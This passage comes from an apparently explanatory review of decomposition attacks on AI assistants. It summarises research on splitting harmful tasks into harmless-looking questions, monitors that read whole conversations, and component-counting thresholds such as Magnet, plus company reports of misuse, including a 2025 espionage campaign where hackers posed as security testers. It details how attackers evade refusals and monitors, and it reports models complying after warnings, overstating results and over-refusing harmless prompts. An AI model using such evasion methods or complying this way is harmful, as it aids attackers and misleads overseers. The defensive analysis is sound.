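| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Precision for single prompts soon falls almost to zero. It stays much higher with the records, though part of the difference probably comes from what each column counts, since harmful prompts become rarer further down the table but harmful users don't necessarily. Even with the records, 81% to 87% of the flags were wrong. The paper calls these percentages the "false positive rate", but that term normally means the share of innocent users who get flagged, which would be a different and probably much smaller number.

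On a real service, attackers would be very rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,999 innocent people, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users would be an attacker. That might be tolerable if a flag only led to a closer look, as with the bank reports on cash deposits, but the design by Brown and colleagues blocks all further requests from a flagged user.

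### What 50 multiple-choice questions can show

Fifty questions is a small sample. Brown and colleagues report GPT-5's score as 50.6% plus or minus 2.2 points, but this margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the 50 were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error would be about seven points, so another 50 questions could easily have given 43% or 58%. Brown and colleagues also made a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, which showed a smaller uplift because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

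The answer key is another weakness, because Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it. A mistake shared by all three would therefore count as correct. The questions do seem to measure knowledge of biology, however. The ranking of ten models on these questions had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on other biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

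Choosing the right answer to a question is much easier than using the knowledge in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

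The models may still have helped. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a twofold benefit, and the people with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But their advantage was much smaller than one would expect from the models' test scores. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits James Frank's remark about the Livermore bomb design that understanding is harder to pass on than documents.

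The results are different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on biology problems with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. They did substantially better than novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on several tests. The result from Brown and colleagues therefore shows that a refusal may not keep an answer from someone who wants it, but not how much closer the answer brings them to causing harm. When causing harm requires laboratory work, the evidence so far suggests that getting the answer is only a small part of the task.

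### Whether the risk grows with capability

A more capable model gives better answers to harmless questions, so its answers should also be more useful in combination. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tried to make this argument precise. They compared a real model with an ideal one that has learned its training data's pattern of answers perfectly, and proved a limit on how far apart the two can be:

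|R − R*| ≤ √(k × Δ / 2)

- R is the probability that somebody who combines the real model's answers gets a forbidden result.
- R* is the same probability for the ideal model.
- k is the number of questions, each asked in a separate session.
- Δ is the excess loss, meaning how much worse the real model is than the ideal one at predicting an answer. It is measured in nats per answer, and Liao and colleagues assume that it doesn't rise as models grow.

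The proof treats the excess loss as a distance between the two models' answers. Because the sessions are independent, the distances for k questions add up to k × Δ. Combining the answers can't increase this total, since the person combining them only processes what the models supplied. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the difference in any outcome's probability between the two models to at most the square root of half the total.

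Suppose the ideal model's answers to five questions would produce the forbidden result 60% of the time. If the real model's excess loss is 0.01 nats per answer, its probability of producing that result differs from the ideal model's by at most √(5 × 0.01 / 2), or about 0.16, so it is between 44% and 76%. If a larger model reduces the excess loss to 0.001 nats, the difference is at most 0.05 and the probability is between 55% and 65%.

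The theorem shows only that a model's risk must move towards the ideal model's risk as the excess loss shrinks. It does not prove that the larger model is more dangerous, because the smaller one's risk could have been 70%, in which case the larger one would be safer. If the training data doesn't contain the pieces of a harmful result, the ideal model's risk may be close to zero, and a better model's risk would then approach zero too.

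The bound is also very loose for real models, because the excess loss is added up over the whole answer. Once k × Δ reaches 2, the formula allows a difference of 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. With five questions, an excess loss of 0.4 nats per answer is enough to reach that point, or 0.002 nats per word for a 200-word answer. Safety training loosens the bound further, because it deliberately moves a model away from the answers in its training data. The theorem therefore describes how the risk could grow with capability, but doesn't estimate it for any model in use.

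Liao and colleagues looked for the effect in small models they trained themselves. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to site WikiHow, broke them into separate facts, and put only the facts into the training data. Larger models assigned a higher probability to the original instructions, which were not in the training data. According to the paper's appendix, models trained on facts from other instructions did worse on the same test, and the difference grew with model size. That would be good evidence that the models were combining the facts. The main text instead describes the comparison as a test on other instructions that had their own supporting facts, which would be weaker evidence.

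### The test with 600 harmful goals

Liao and colleagues then tested existing models on 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from exam cheating to bioterrorism. They divided each goal into five questions and put the questions to eight models. A separate 14-billion-parameter model, altered so that it would not refuse, combined each model's answers. Four AI judges compared the combined answers in pairs and chose the more useful one for achieving the goal.

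Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judges more often preferred larger models' results. Between families, size mattered less than how often a model refused to answer. DeepSeek-Chat did relatively poorly, probably because it refused 11.1% of the questions outright, more than any other model.

GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright, but it partially refused 19.2%, the highest rate of the eight models. In a partial refusal, the model declines the request but still provides some useful information. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to help keep up a false emergency alert but listed what makes a genuine one credible, which would also help a public official write better warnings.

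Such fragments can clearly help someone who is combining answers, but the test doesn't show how much they contributed, because GPT-5.2 answered the other 79% of the questions without refusing at all. GPT-5 had earlier answered fewer than half of the parts in the test by Brown and colleagues. The questions in that test were all about hazardous biology, where companies have concentrated their safeguards, while many of the 600 goals concerned more ordinary wrongdoing.

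The judges are a weak point. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 81% of the goals, but all four agreed for only 20.5%. In a separate test, judges scored each result alone from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but even Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, averaged 0.85. Such a small model seems unlikely to have given expert help with 600 harmful goals, so either the judges were generous or the model that combined the answers added its own knowledge, despite instructions not to.

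Liao and colleagues did not measure what that model could have produced without any answers, or how each of the eight would have answered if asked directly. Their comparison therefore ranks the models but doesn't measure uplift as Brown and colleagues define it. The two tests suggest that the risk depends on both a model's knowledge and how often it refuses. Greater capability probably raises the risk if the refusal rate stays the same, but it rarely does from one model to the next.

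### When all the pieces are in one place

A model can miss a harmful request split across separate sessions because it never sees all the pieces at once. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) instead presented the pieces together. They divided each of 100 harmful requests into two to four pieces and gave a model all the pieces of a request with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. In some versions, they scattered the pieces through long passages from unrelated books. For comparison, they also included the original request in full.

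This table shows the average share of safe responses from 15 models. Lengths are in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process.

| Unrelated text | Request stated in full | Request inferred from pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

These figures flatter the models, because a response counted as unsafe only if it fulfilled the harmful request completely. Partial help counted as safe.

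Results also varied widely between models. With no unrelated text, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to at least 90% of the divided requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for fewer than 10%. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 still gave safe responses in 75% to 82% of cases, but GPT-oss-120b had fallen to between 37% and 44%. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

GPT-oss-20b could usually put the pieces of a divided request together, but often failed to treat the result as something to refuse. To test the first part, Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way. The model worked out the full request in 95% to 100% of cases, even at 64,000 tokens. With harmful requests of the same length, it responded safely as little as 40% of the time.

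At 64,000 tokens, raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort increased its share of safe responses from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues also read the reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b, which failed to recognise the assembled request as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. In another 10% of cases at high effort, it gave a warning but then complied.

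Extra safety training helped too. One method, SafePATH, raised a small model's share of safe responses to divided requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 1.6% to 41.2%.

The experiment measures recognition rather than uplift, because the user already has all the pieces. A separate model checked the 300 sets and found that 53.7% contained at least one piece that showed some sign of harm on its own. The models may therefore do even worse when every piece is harmless on its own, although a person might miss the harm in those sets too. The result is still some evidence that having all the pieces is not enough for an assistant to notice that they are dangerous together.

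### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed that companies use a separate model to detect harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. After each new message, a small model rereads the conversation so far and assesses what the requests could accomplish together.

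Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested the idea on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks written by Chen and colleagues. They had a model act out each task as a conversation between a user and an AI agent with simulated tools. A monitor given only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.904, and one given the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.960. When each was set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, the first caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%.

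Both figures are much higher than Llama Guard's 0.60 on single prompts, but the tests aren't comparable. An agent's monitor can observe harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Brown and colleagues gave their detector only a user's question, and compared it with harmless questions on similar subjects.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised the alarm. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the agent achieved its final goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and delivers stolen passwords at message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 would be too late.

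By this standard, the monitor that read the whole conversation timed its first alarm well in only 17% of the harmful conversations, and the best monitor did so in only 50%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early alarm is better than none if the task really is harmful. But an honest user might have made exactly the same requests up to that point, so the monitor could not yet have distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones.

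Two AI raters independently marked where the harm began in 40 conversations and chose the same message in only 67.5% of them, so the correct moment is open to dispute. A monitor can therefore be good at sorting finished conversations into harmful and harmless without being able to identify the point at which the combined requests became harmful, which an aggregation threshold has to specify.

A monitor built for divided requests can also miss other dangers. Pramod and colleagues tried the same monitor on conversations in which the harmful instruction came from a web page or email that the agent had read, and its AUC fell to 0.52. When they told it to judge the agent's actions instead of the intent behind the requests, its AUC rose to 0.985 on these conversations and fell by less than 0.01 on divided requests.

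All of these monitors need the whole conversation, but Liao and colleagues point out that a user can withhold it by starting a new session for each question. The company must then work out which sessions belong together, by searching past questions for related ones or by keeping an inventory of what each user has obtained, as *Magnet* (2026) proposes.

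## Reported misuse of assistants in small steps

Researchers who split a task into separate questions for a test know which questions belong together, but an AI company has to work this out from its users' activity. It can examine one message, one conversation, one account or all the accounts in an operation, and requests that look harmless at one level may look alarming at the next. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse it finds, and Anthropic now does the same. These reports give some idea of the level at which people notice real operations.

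### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

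The hackers chose the targets, and a program they had written divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The program kept track of the whole attack, while each job, according to Anthropic, "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The hackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Real security firms do the same jobs with the network owner's permission, and Claude could not check whether the owner had given it.

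A single message therefore showed a routine job. Reading the whole conversation could make the job look even more innocent, because it included the hackers' cover story. The amount of activity was harder to disguise. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At peak activity, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could match.

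Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but doesn't explain exactly what its systems picked up. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The company seems to have noticed the volume of work before it understood the jobs' combined purpose. A slower group doing the same jobs might have avoided detection for longer.

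The claim that every job looked legitimate is less convincing for the later stages, when Claude sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A security tester may need to prove that a thief could reach a client's data, but has little reason to rank the client's secrets this way. Part of the failure may therefore resemble the laboratory result in which models received all the pieces of a harmful request and still complied.

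Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early and working on ways to investigate large operations spread across many sources.

### Doubts about the espionage report

CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as the address of an attacking computer, that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders could not tell without them whether they had been victims too. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Live Science's *Experts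 divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* adds that experts questioned how autonomous the operation was.

Anthropic had already conceded in its report that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that their own contribution was to connect them. That makes the case less impressive as hacking, but it is what one would expect of the mosaic effect. Anthropic also said that Claude frequently overstated its results, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The day after publication, the company corrected its summary, which had wrongly given the peak request rate as thousands per second.

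Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, answered questions about the campaign at a congressional hearing that December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Testimony from the company is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators of compromise for many of its cases, which meets Beaumont's main complaint for those cases but not for the 2025 campaign.

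### An hour of questions before the Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was barely damaged. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to TechSpot, he asked the questions over the course of an hour in the days before the explosion.

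Las Vegas sheriff Kevin McMahill called generative AI a "game-changer". According to Michigan Public (2025), he said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

Both statements can be true, since a source can help someone by collecting public facts, as the government argued about Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. But ChatGPT's help to Livelsberger was probably small, though nobody can say how he would have managed with a search engine alone. A search engine would have answered a question about fireworks law in a few minutes. Livelsberger also chose his own questions and had military training. TechSpot calls ChatGPT instrumental in the explosion's success, but investigators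 were still unsure exactly what had detonated the load when police described the questions.

In the espionage campaign, Claude did most of the hackers' work. Everything it used might have been available to them elsewhere, but they would still have needed people to scan the networks, write the code and read the stolen files. An assistant that carries out tasks can therefore help attackers a great deal even if it gives them no new facts.

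The Las Vegas questions were also much easier to connect because one person asked them all within an hour. A company would not have needed long-term records or a way to link accounts. A reviewer would have had no reason to worry about the fireworks question alone but might well have been concerned by the full set, although people who shoot at explosive targets for sport could ask similar questions. As far as the published accounts show, nobody noticed until police reviewed the man's searches after his death.

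### Job applications from people who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to get jobs under false identities. They produced résumés, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, then invented more people to give references. They also appear to have used ChatGPT to answer questions during interviews. Once hired, they used it to write code and chat with colleagues. The pattern matched published descriptions of a scheme to earn money for North Korea, but OpenAI could not establish where the users were.

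Cover letters and references are ordinary documents, but they reveal a fraud when the same person has written both under different names. A single conversation may contain only the cover letter. An account with résumés for 20 people looks more unusual, but it could belong to a careers adviser. Documents written for both the applicants and their supposed referees are much harder to explain innocently, but finding them together may require looking at several accounts.

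Some requests were suspicious on their own. The users asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from countries their employer did not allow. A detector could look for such requests and then check what else the account had written.

OpenAI banned dozens of accounts but said it could see only a small portion of the activity. Employers had other information, such as an applicant's identity documents and where a company laptop was switched on. OpenAI shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, who could compare them with their own information.

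### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, a single request revealed little.

| Operation | A typical request | What the requests served together |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing for Russian customers | Ask a supplier for a price | Getting goods around European trade controls |
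| Weapons group in Yemen | Write part of a control program | Guiding a rocket |
| Dating apps run from China | Reply to a message in character | Passing off more than 4,700 AI characters as real people |
| Copying Claude's abilities | Solve a programming problem | Training a competing model |

Anthropic called the purchasing requests "individually mundane". But the same user also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way to evade trade controls, so someone who read the whole account would have found their purpose.

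In the dating case, the apps' advertising promised that everyone on them was human. Their instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, which can be legitimate if customers know they are talking to an AI. Anthropic concluded that the deception was not visible within any conversation, so reading every one would not have been enough to detect it. At least 25,000 people talked to the characters during two weeks in April 2026.

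The group in Yemen split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude, so discovering the operation did not undo the help already given.

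An Iranian case comes closest to the laboratory tests of divided questions. The user was developing tools to spy on people in Iran and worked through 16 organisations registered with Anthropic, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user later split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic does not give a refusal rate for those sessions, so readers cannot calculate how much splitting the work helped.

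In distillation, a competitor copies a model by training on its answers. Each answer adds a little more training material, so a running total of answers is a reasonable measure of the harm. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to a similar effort against its own model. A limit on each account would miss most of this activity unless the company also knew which accounts to count together.

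### Linking accounts to an operation

Investigators link accounts by looking for features that separate users are unlikely to share. Anthropic connected two groups of accounts in a Chinese surveillance operation through their shared infrastructure. It also traced 29 accounts to one man in Bangladesh, who rotated through them while using the same program to produce false news. In a case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) found members of a group posting evidence of their activities on Telegram, and concluded that one Russian-speaking operator was managing several accounts.

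Companies sometimes need a tip from outsiders to connect the pieces of an operation. Anthropic found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic found another operation in Kenya after OpenAI told it about users who had returned after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operations seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several companies' models, which is why companies need this help.

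Many people can also share one account. While investigating a grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox, Anthropic found that the account behind it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A company that reviewed all the requests from such an account together could mistake unrelated people's questions for parts of a plan that none of them had. Stolen access keys cause a similar problem because the thief's requests are mixed with the rightful owner's.

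The people in an operation may not see all of it either. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives apparently controlled through a false identity. OpenAI said the centre's local employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They did much of the published research themselves, without AI, so even a complete record of their ChatGPT use would have omitted much of the centre's output.

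### Incidents without a comparison group

These reports describe only operations that somebody caught. They would not include a group that divided its work so well that no one connected the pieces. The espionage campaign was discovered because of its sustained activity, but this doesn't mean that most such campaigns are detected.

The reports also can't provide a rate of misuse. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many operations it missed and how many users were honest. To calculate a detector's precision, one would need to know how many innocent accounts investigators examined and cleared. The nearest figure comes from a 30-day search of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian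 science. Anthropic searched only institutions that already worried it, so the proportion among all users would be very different.

The companies choose what to publish and have commercial reasons to care how it looks. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released the September report. A dramatic case can make the model look powerful and the company look vigilant. But the report also describes safeguard failures, including a surveillance operation in which Claude complied across many sessions and no one intervened. A report written purely as advertising would probably have left that out.

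Measuring what the assistant added is harder still, because nobody observes the same group working without AI. Anthropic's investigators estimate this uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation. More output does not always mean more harm. One network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted few real readers.

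## Setting a threshold on what one user has obtained

To catch misuse spread over weeks or months, an AI company could count what each user has obtained and act when the count reaches a preset limit. Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman describe such a system in *Magnet*, published in August 2026. Their rule defines the four things an aggregation threshold needs. A piece is one component of a known harm, the count covers everything obtained under one user ID, the counting period has no end, and the limit is a fraction of the components on a list.

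### How the count works

In Magnet, experts list the components someone would need to cause each kind of harm. For example, suppose a bakery doesn't want an AI assistant to help rivals copy its celebration cake. Its pastry chef would list the six components a rival would need: the sponge recipe, the filling, the icing, the baking schedule, the tin size and the decoration.

After each conversation, a language model reads the assistant's replies but not the user's questions. It records a row with a 1 for each component the replies supplied and a 0 for the rest. The system then merges the rows with a logical OR, so a component gets a 1 if it has a 1 in any row.

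| Session | Sponge | Filling | Icing | Schedule | Tin | Decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: cake for an aunt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday: essay on Roman roads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday: icing again, and tins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The merged row has three of the six components. If the company has set the limit at half, the system flags this user, and a reviewer can see which three components led to the flag. The two questions about icing count as one component, and the essay on Roman roads doesn't count toward the total.

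Unlike the per-user record that Brown and colleagues tested, Magnet can count information from questions that don't look suspicious. It counts the size of the tin because the chef listed it. It can therefore detect complementary pieces, but only if somebody has already worked out that they belong together.

The threshold level is harder to justify when the pieces are complementary. Counting three of six components as half the harm makes sense if each one brings the rival closer to copying the cake. If a copy is worthless without all six, someone with three has gained nothing yet, and someone with five may need only one short question to get the last one.

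### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman first checked whether spreading a task over several sessions helps an attacker. They used two harmful goals, a phishing kit for stealing passwords and a homemade incendiary device, and made 1,080 attempts with nine models. An attempt succeeded if it produced half of the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% succeeded when the whole task was in one message, 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session, but separate sessions made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

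They then compared three ways of detecting such attacks in 336 scenarios. The first judged each session alone. The second judged together the 20 messages from a user's whole history that most resembled descriptions of known attacks. The third was Magnet. The F1 score in this table is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
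|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 closest messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 95.5% (calculated from the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 other histories. If that was the test set, judging each session alone caught 75 attacks, judging the 20 closest messages caught 121, and Magnet caught 126. Looking across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the simpler method that also looked across sessions. There is still little evidence that using a list of components works better than other ways of reading a history.

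The test also favours a method that counts components, because Isak and Dressman defined a successful attack by counting them. They used different models to label and detect the attacks, which removes one source of bias, but the label and the detector still use the same idea of harm. If an attacker could do serious damage with a third of the items, that attempt would still be labelled a failure.

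The same arithmetic gives Magnet six false alarms among the 168 other histories, or 3.6%. Some of these may have been failed attacks, which that half of the test mixed with real ChatGPT conversations. If the rate did apply to honest users on a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, Magnet would catch 75 attackers and flag about 35,700 honest people. Six cases are too few to estimate the rate well, but even a tenth of it would mean flagging more than 3,500 honest people.

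Isak and Dressman acknowledge most of their work's limits. They studied only two kinds of harm. They call the 50% success mark and the equal weighting of items "conventions rather than principled choices". They assumed an attacker who keeps to one user ID and does not adapt to the system. Magnet also detects only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, just as antivirus software recognises only listed viruses.

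### Honest users with long histories

A count that can only rise causes trouble for honest people who use an assistant a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six cake components turns up by chance in 2% of an honest user's sessions, independently of the others. The chance that a particular component is still missing after n sessions is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten sessions. The user then has an 18% chance of holding any given component and about an 8% chance of holding at least three of the six.

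| Sessions | Chance of holding three or more | Chance of holding all six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 30 | 57% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 43% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 99% |

With the limit at three of the six components, the system would flag nearly every honest user by the hundredth session. Raising the limit to all six only delays the problem. Somebody who uses an assistant for work could easily reach 100 sessions in a few months.

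Real users vary more than this. Most may never ask about cakes, while a keen baker might obtain each component in 20% of sessions and would have a 99.8% chance of reaching three components after ten sessions. Most false alarms would involve people who know the subject well.

The 2% could also come from mistakes. If the model that reads the replies wrongly marks a component once in 50 sessions, the result is the same, because a mistaken 1 stays in the merged row. One of Isak and Dressman's tests suggests that the marks are somewhat unreliable. In 100 attacks, they repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times to see whether the copies would crowd out the rest of the evidence. Recall for the 20 closest messages fell from 59% to 43%, though it rose at some of the steps in between. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, with a low of 62%. A logical OR ignores repeats, so Magnet's recall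 should not have changed. Most likely, the model marked the longer text differently.

They also added harmless sessions to the attackers' histories, and Magnet's F1 score hardly changed. This is expected, since a harmless session can't remove a mark. But the test covers only whether an attacker can hide among ordinary requests. Testing whether ordinary requests eventually add up to a false alarm would require running Magnet on honest users with hundreds of sessions each. Magnet would probably do badly on that test, because the OR would also keep any marks that ordinary requests left by mistake.

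One remedy is to let marks expire. If the company wiped the row after every ten sessions, an honest user would have an 8% chance of a flag in each block of ten. Over 100 sessions, the chance of at least one flag would be 56%, down from 99.6% without expiry but still high. Expiry also helps a patient rival, who still has the sponge recipe long after the company has deleted the mark for it.

Choosing rarer components works better. If each turns up in 0.2% of sessions instead of 2%, the chance of holding three reaches about 8% after 100 sessions rather than after ten. An expert can make a component rarer by defining it narrowly, for instance as the bakery's own icing rather than any icing. But a narrower definition misses more close substitutes, and a rival may be satisfied with an icing that tastes nearly the same.

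Weighting the components could also help, and Isak and Dressman suggest it for future work. Suppose the decoration turns up in only 0.1% of honest sessions, and the system flags a user only for holding the decoration and at least two of the other five components. The chance of a false alarm after 100 sessions drops from 99.6% to about 9.5%. But the rule then depends heavily on one component. A rival who has seen the cake in the bakery's window will never ask about the decoration, and so can collect the other five components without being flagged.

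That weakness is general, because Magnet counts only what the assistant supplied. Someone who found four of six components in a library needs only two from the assistant, which is below the limit of half.

### Finding the questions that belong together

Magnet adds up everything a user has obtained, even for different purposes. Icing for a wedding in March and a tin for a school fair in September both go into the merged row. Liao and colleagues, who ran the test with 600 harmful goals, propose first looking for earlier questions that belong to the same task as the new one.

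Ordinary search software is poorly suited to this because it finds questions that resemble each other. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about ticket security features, printing images at home, taking photos for online listings, and resale marketplaces. The questions are about different things, but together they may mean that the person plans to sell fake concert tickets.

Their method has two stages. First, a small model converts each question into a list of numbers, and the system finds the stored questions whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. Liao and colleagues trained this model on pairs of questions from the same task, so that such questions get similar numbers even if they share no words. A second model, which they call the guardrail, takes the new question and the closest stored ones, infers the task they most likely serve, and classifies that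 task as harmful or not.

To test the first stage, they used the divided tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote for their conversation monitor. For each question, they checked how many of the other questions from the same task were among the ten closest to it. The trained model found 76.6% of them, compared with 71.9% for the best general-purpose model, which was more than 25 times as large. After another model reworded the questions to look less alike, the figures fell to 64.9% and 58.8%.

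They tested the second stage on the reworded questions with four guardrails. This table shows the share of harmful cases each one detected.

| Guardrail | One neighbour | Five neighbours | Five questions known to be from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

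More context helped every guardrail. Liao and colleagues conclude that finding the right questions matters more than using a larger guardrail, and the rise from one neighbour to five supports this. But the scores in the last column, where the search makes no mistakes, are only one to four points higher. Given five related questions, the guardrails still missed between 22% and 38% of the harmful cases. Better search would prevent few of these misses, which resemble the failures that Fu and colleagues found when a model had every piece but didn't recognise the whole.

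Oddly, with one or three neighbours, the guardrails caught more harmful cases using neighbours found by the search than using questions known to belong to the task. Liao and colleagues think this is because the search picks the most revealing questions, while the comparison chose from the task's questions at random. Another possibility is that some neighbours came from a different harmful task, so the guardrail correctly flagged a case because of questions that weren't part of it.

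A real company would have to search a much larger collection, so Liao and colleagues hid the divided tasks among 50,000 real questions from ChatGPT users. The closest match still came from the right task 95.7% of the time, so unrelated questions had little effect. The figure fell to 77.2% when they added five similar questions from other tasks for each question tested. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, almost every question has similar ones. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models they compared found the right task for 88.0% to 95.7% of the harmless questions but only 51.3% to 62.2% of the harmful ones.

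These collections also mixed questions from many people. Searching across users could link one person's accounts, which a count by user ID can't do, but it could also link strangers. If one person asks about ticket security and another about resale sites, the guardrail may treat their questions as parts of a fraud that neither intends. Liao and colleagues warn that their method could block honest users in this way.

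A company could combine the two approaches by counting components only across sessions that seem to serve the same task. The wedding icing and the school-fair tin would then be counted separately, and honest users' totals would grow more slowly. Neither paper tests this, and an attacker's total would also be lower whenever the search missed a connection between sessions.

### Counting what someone obtained or judging what they want

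Isak and Dressman argue that a company should track what an assistant has produced because users can lie about their purpose. A rival can claim to be baking for a grandchild, but the reply contains the icing recipe whether or not that is true. A system that depends on judging intent fails when a user lies convincingly. The espionage campaign supports their argument, since the hackers got far by posing as security testers.

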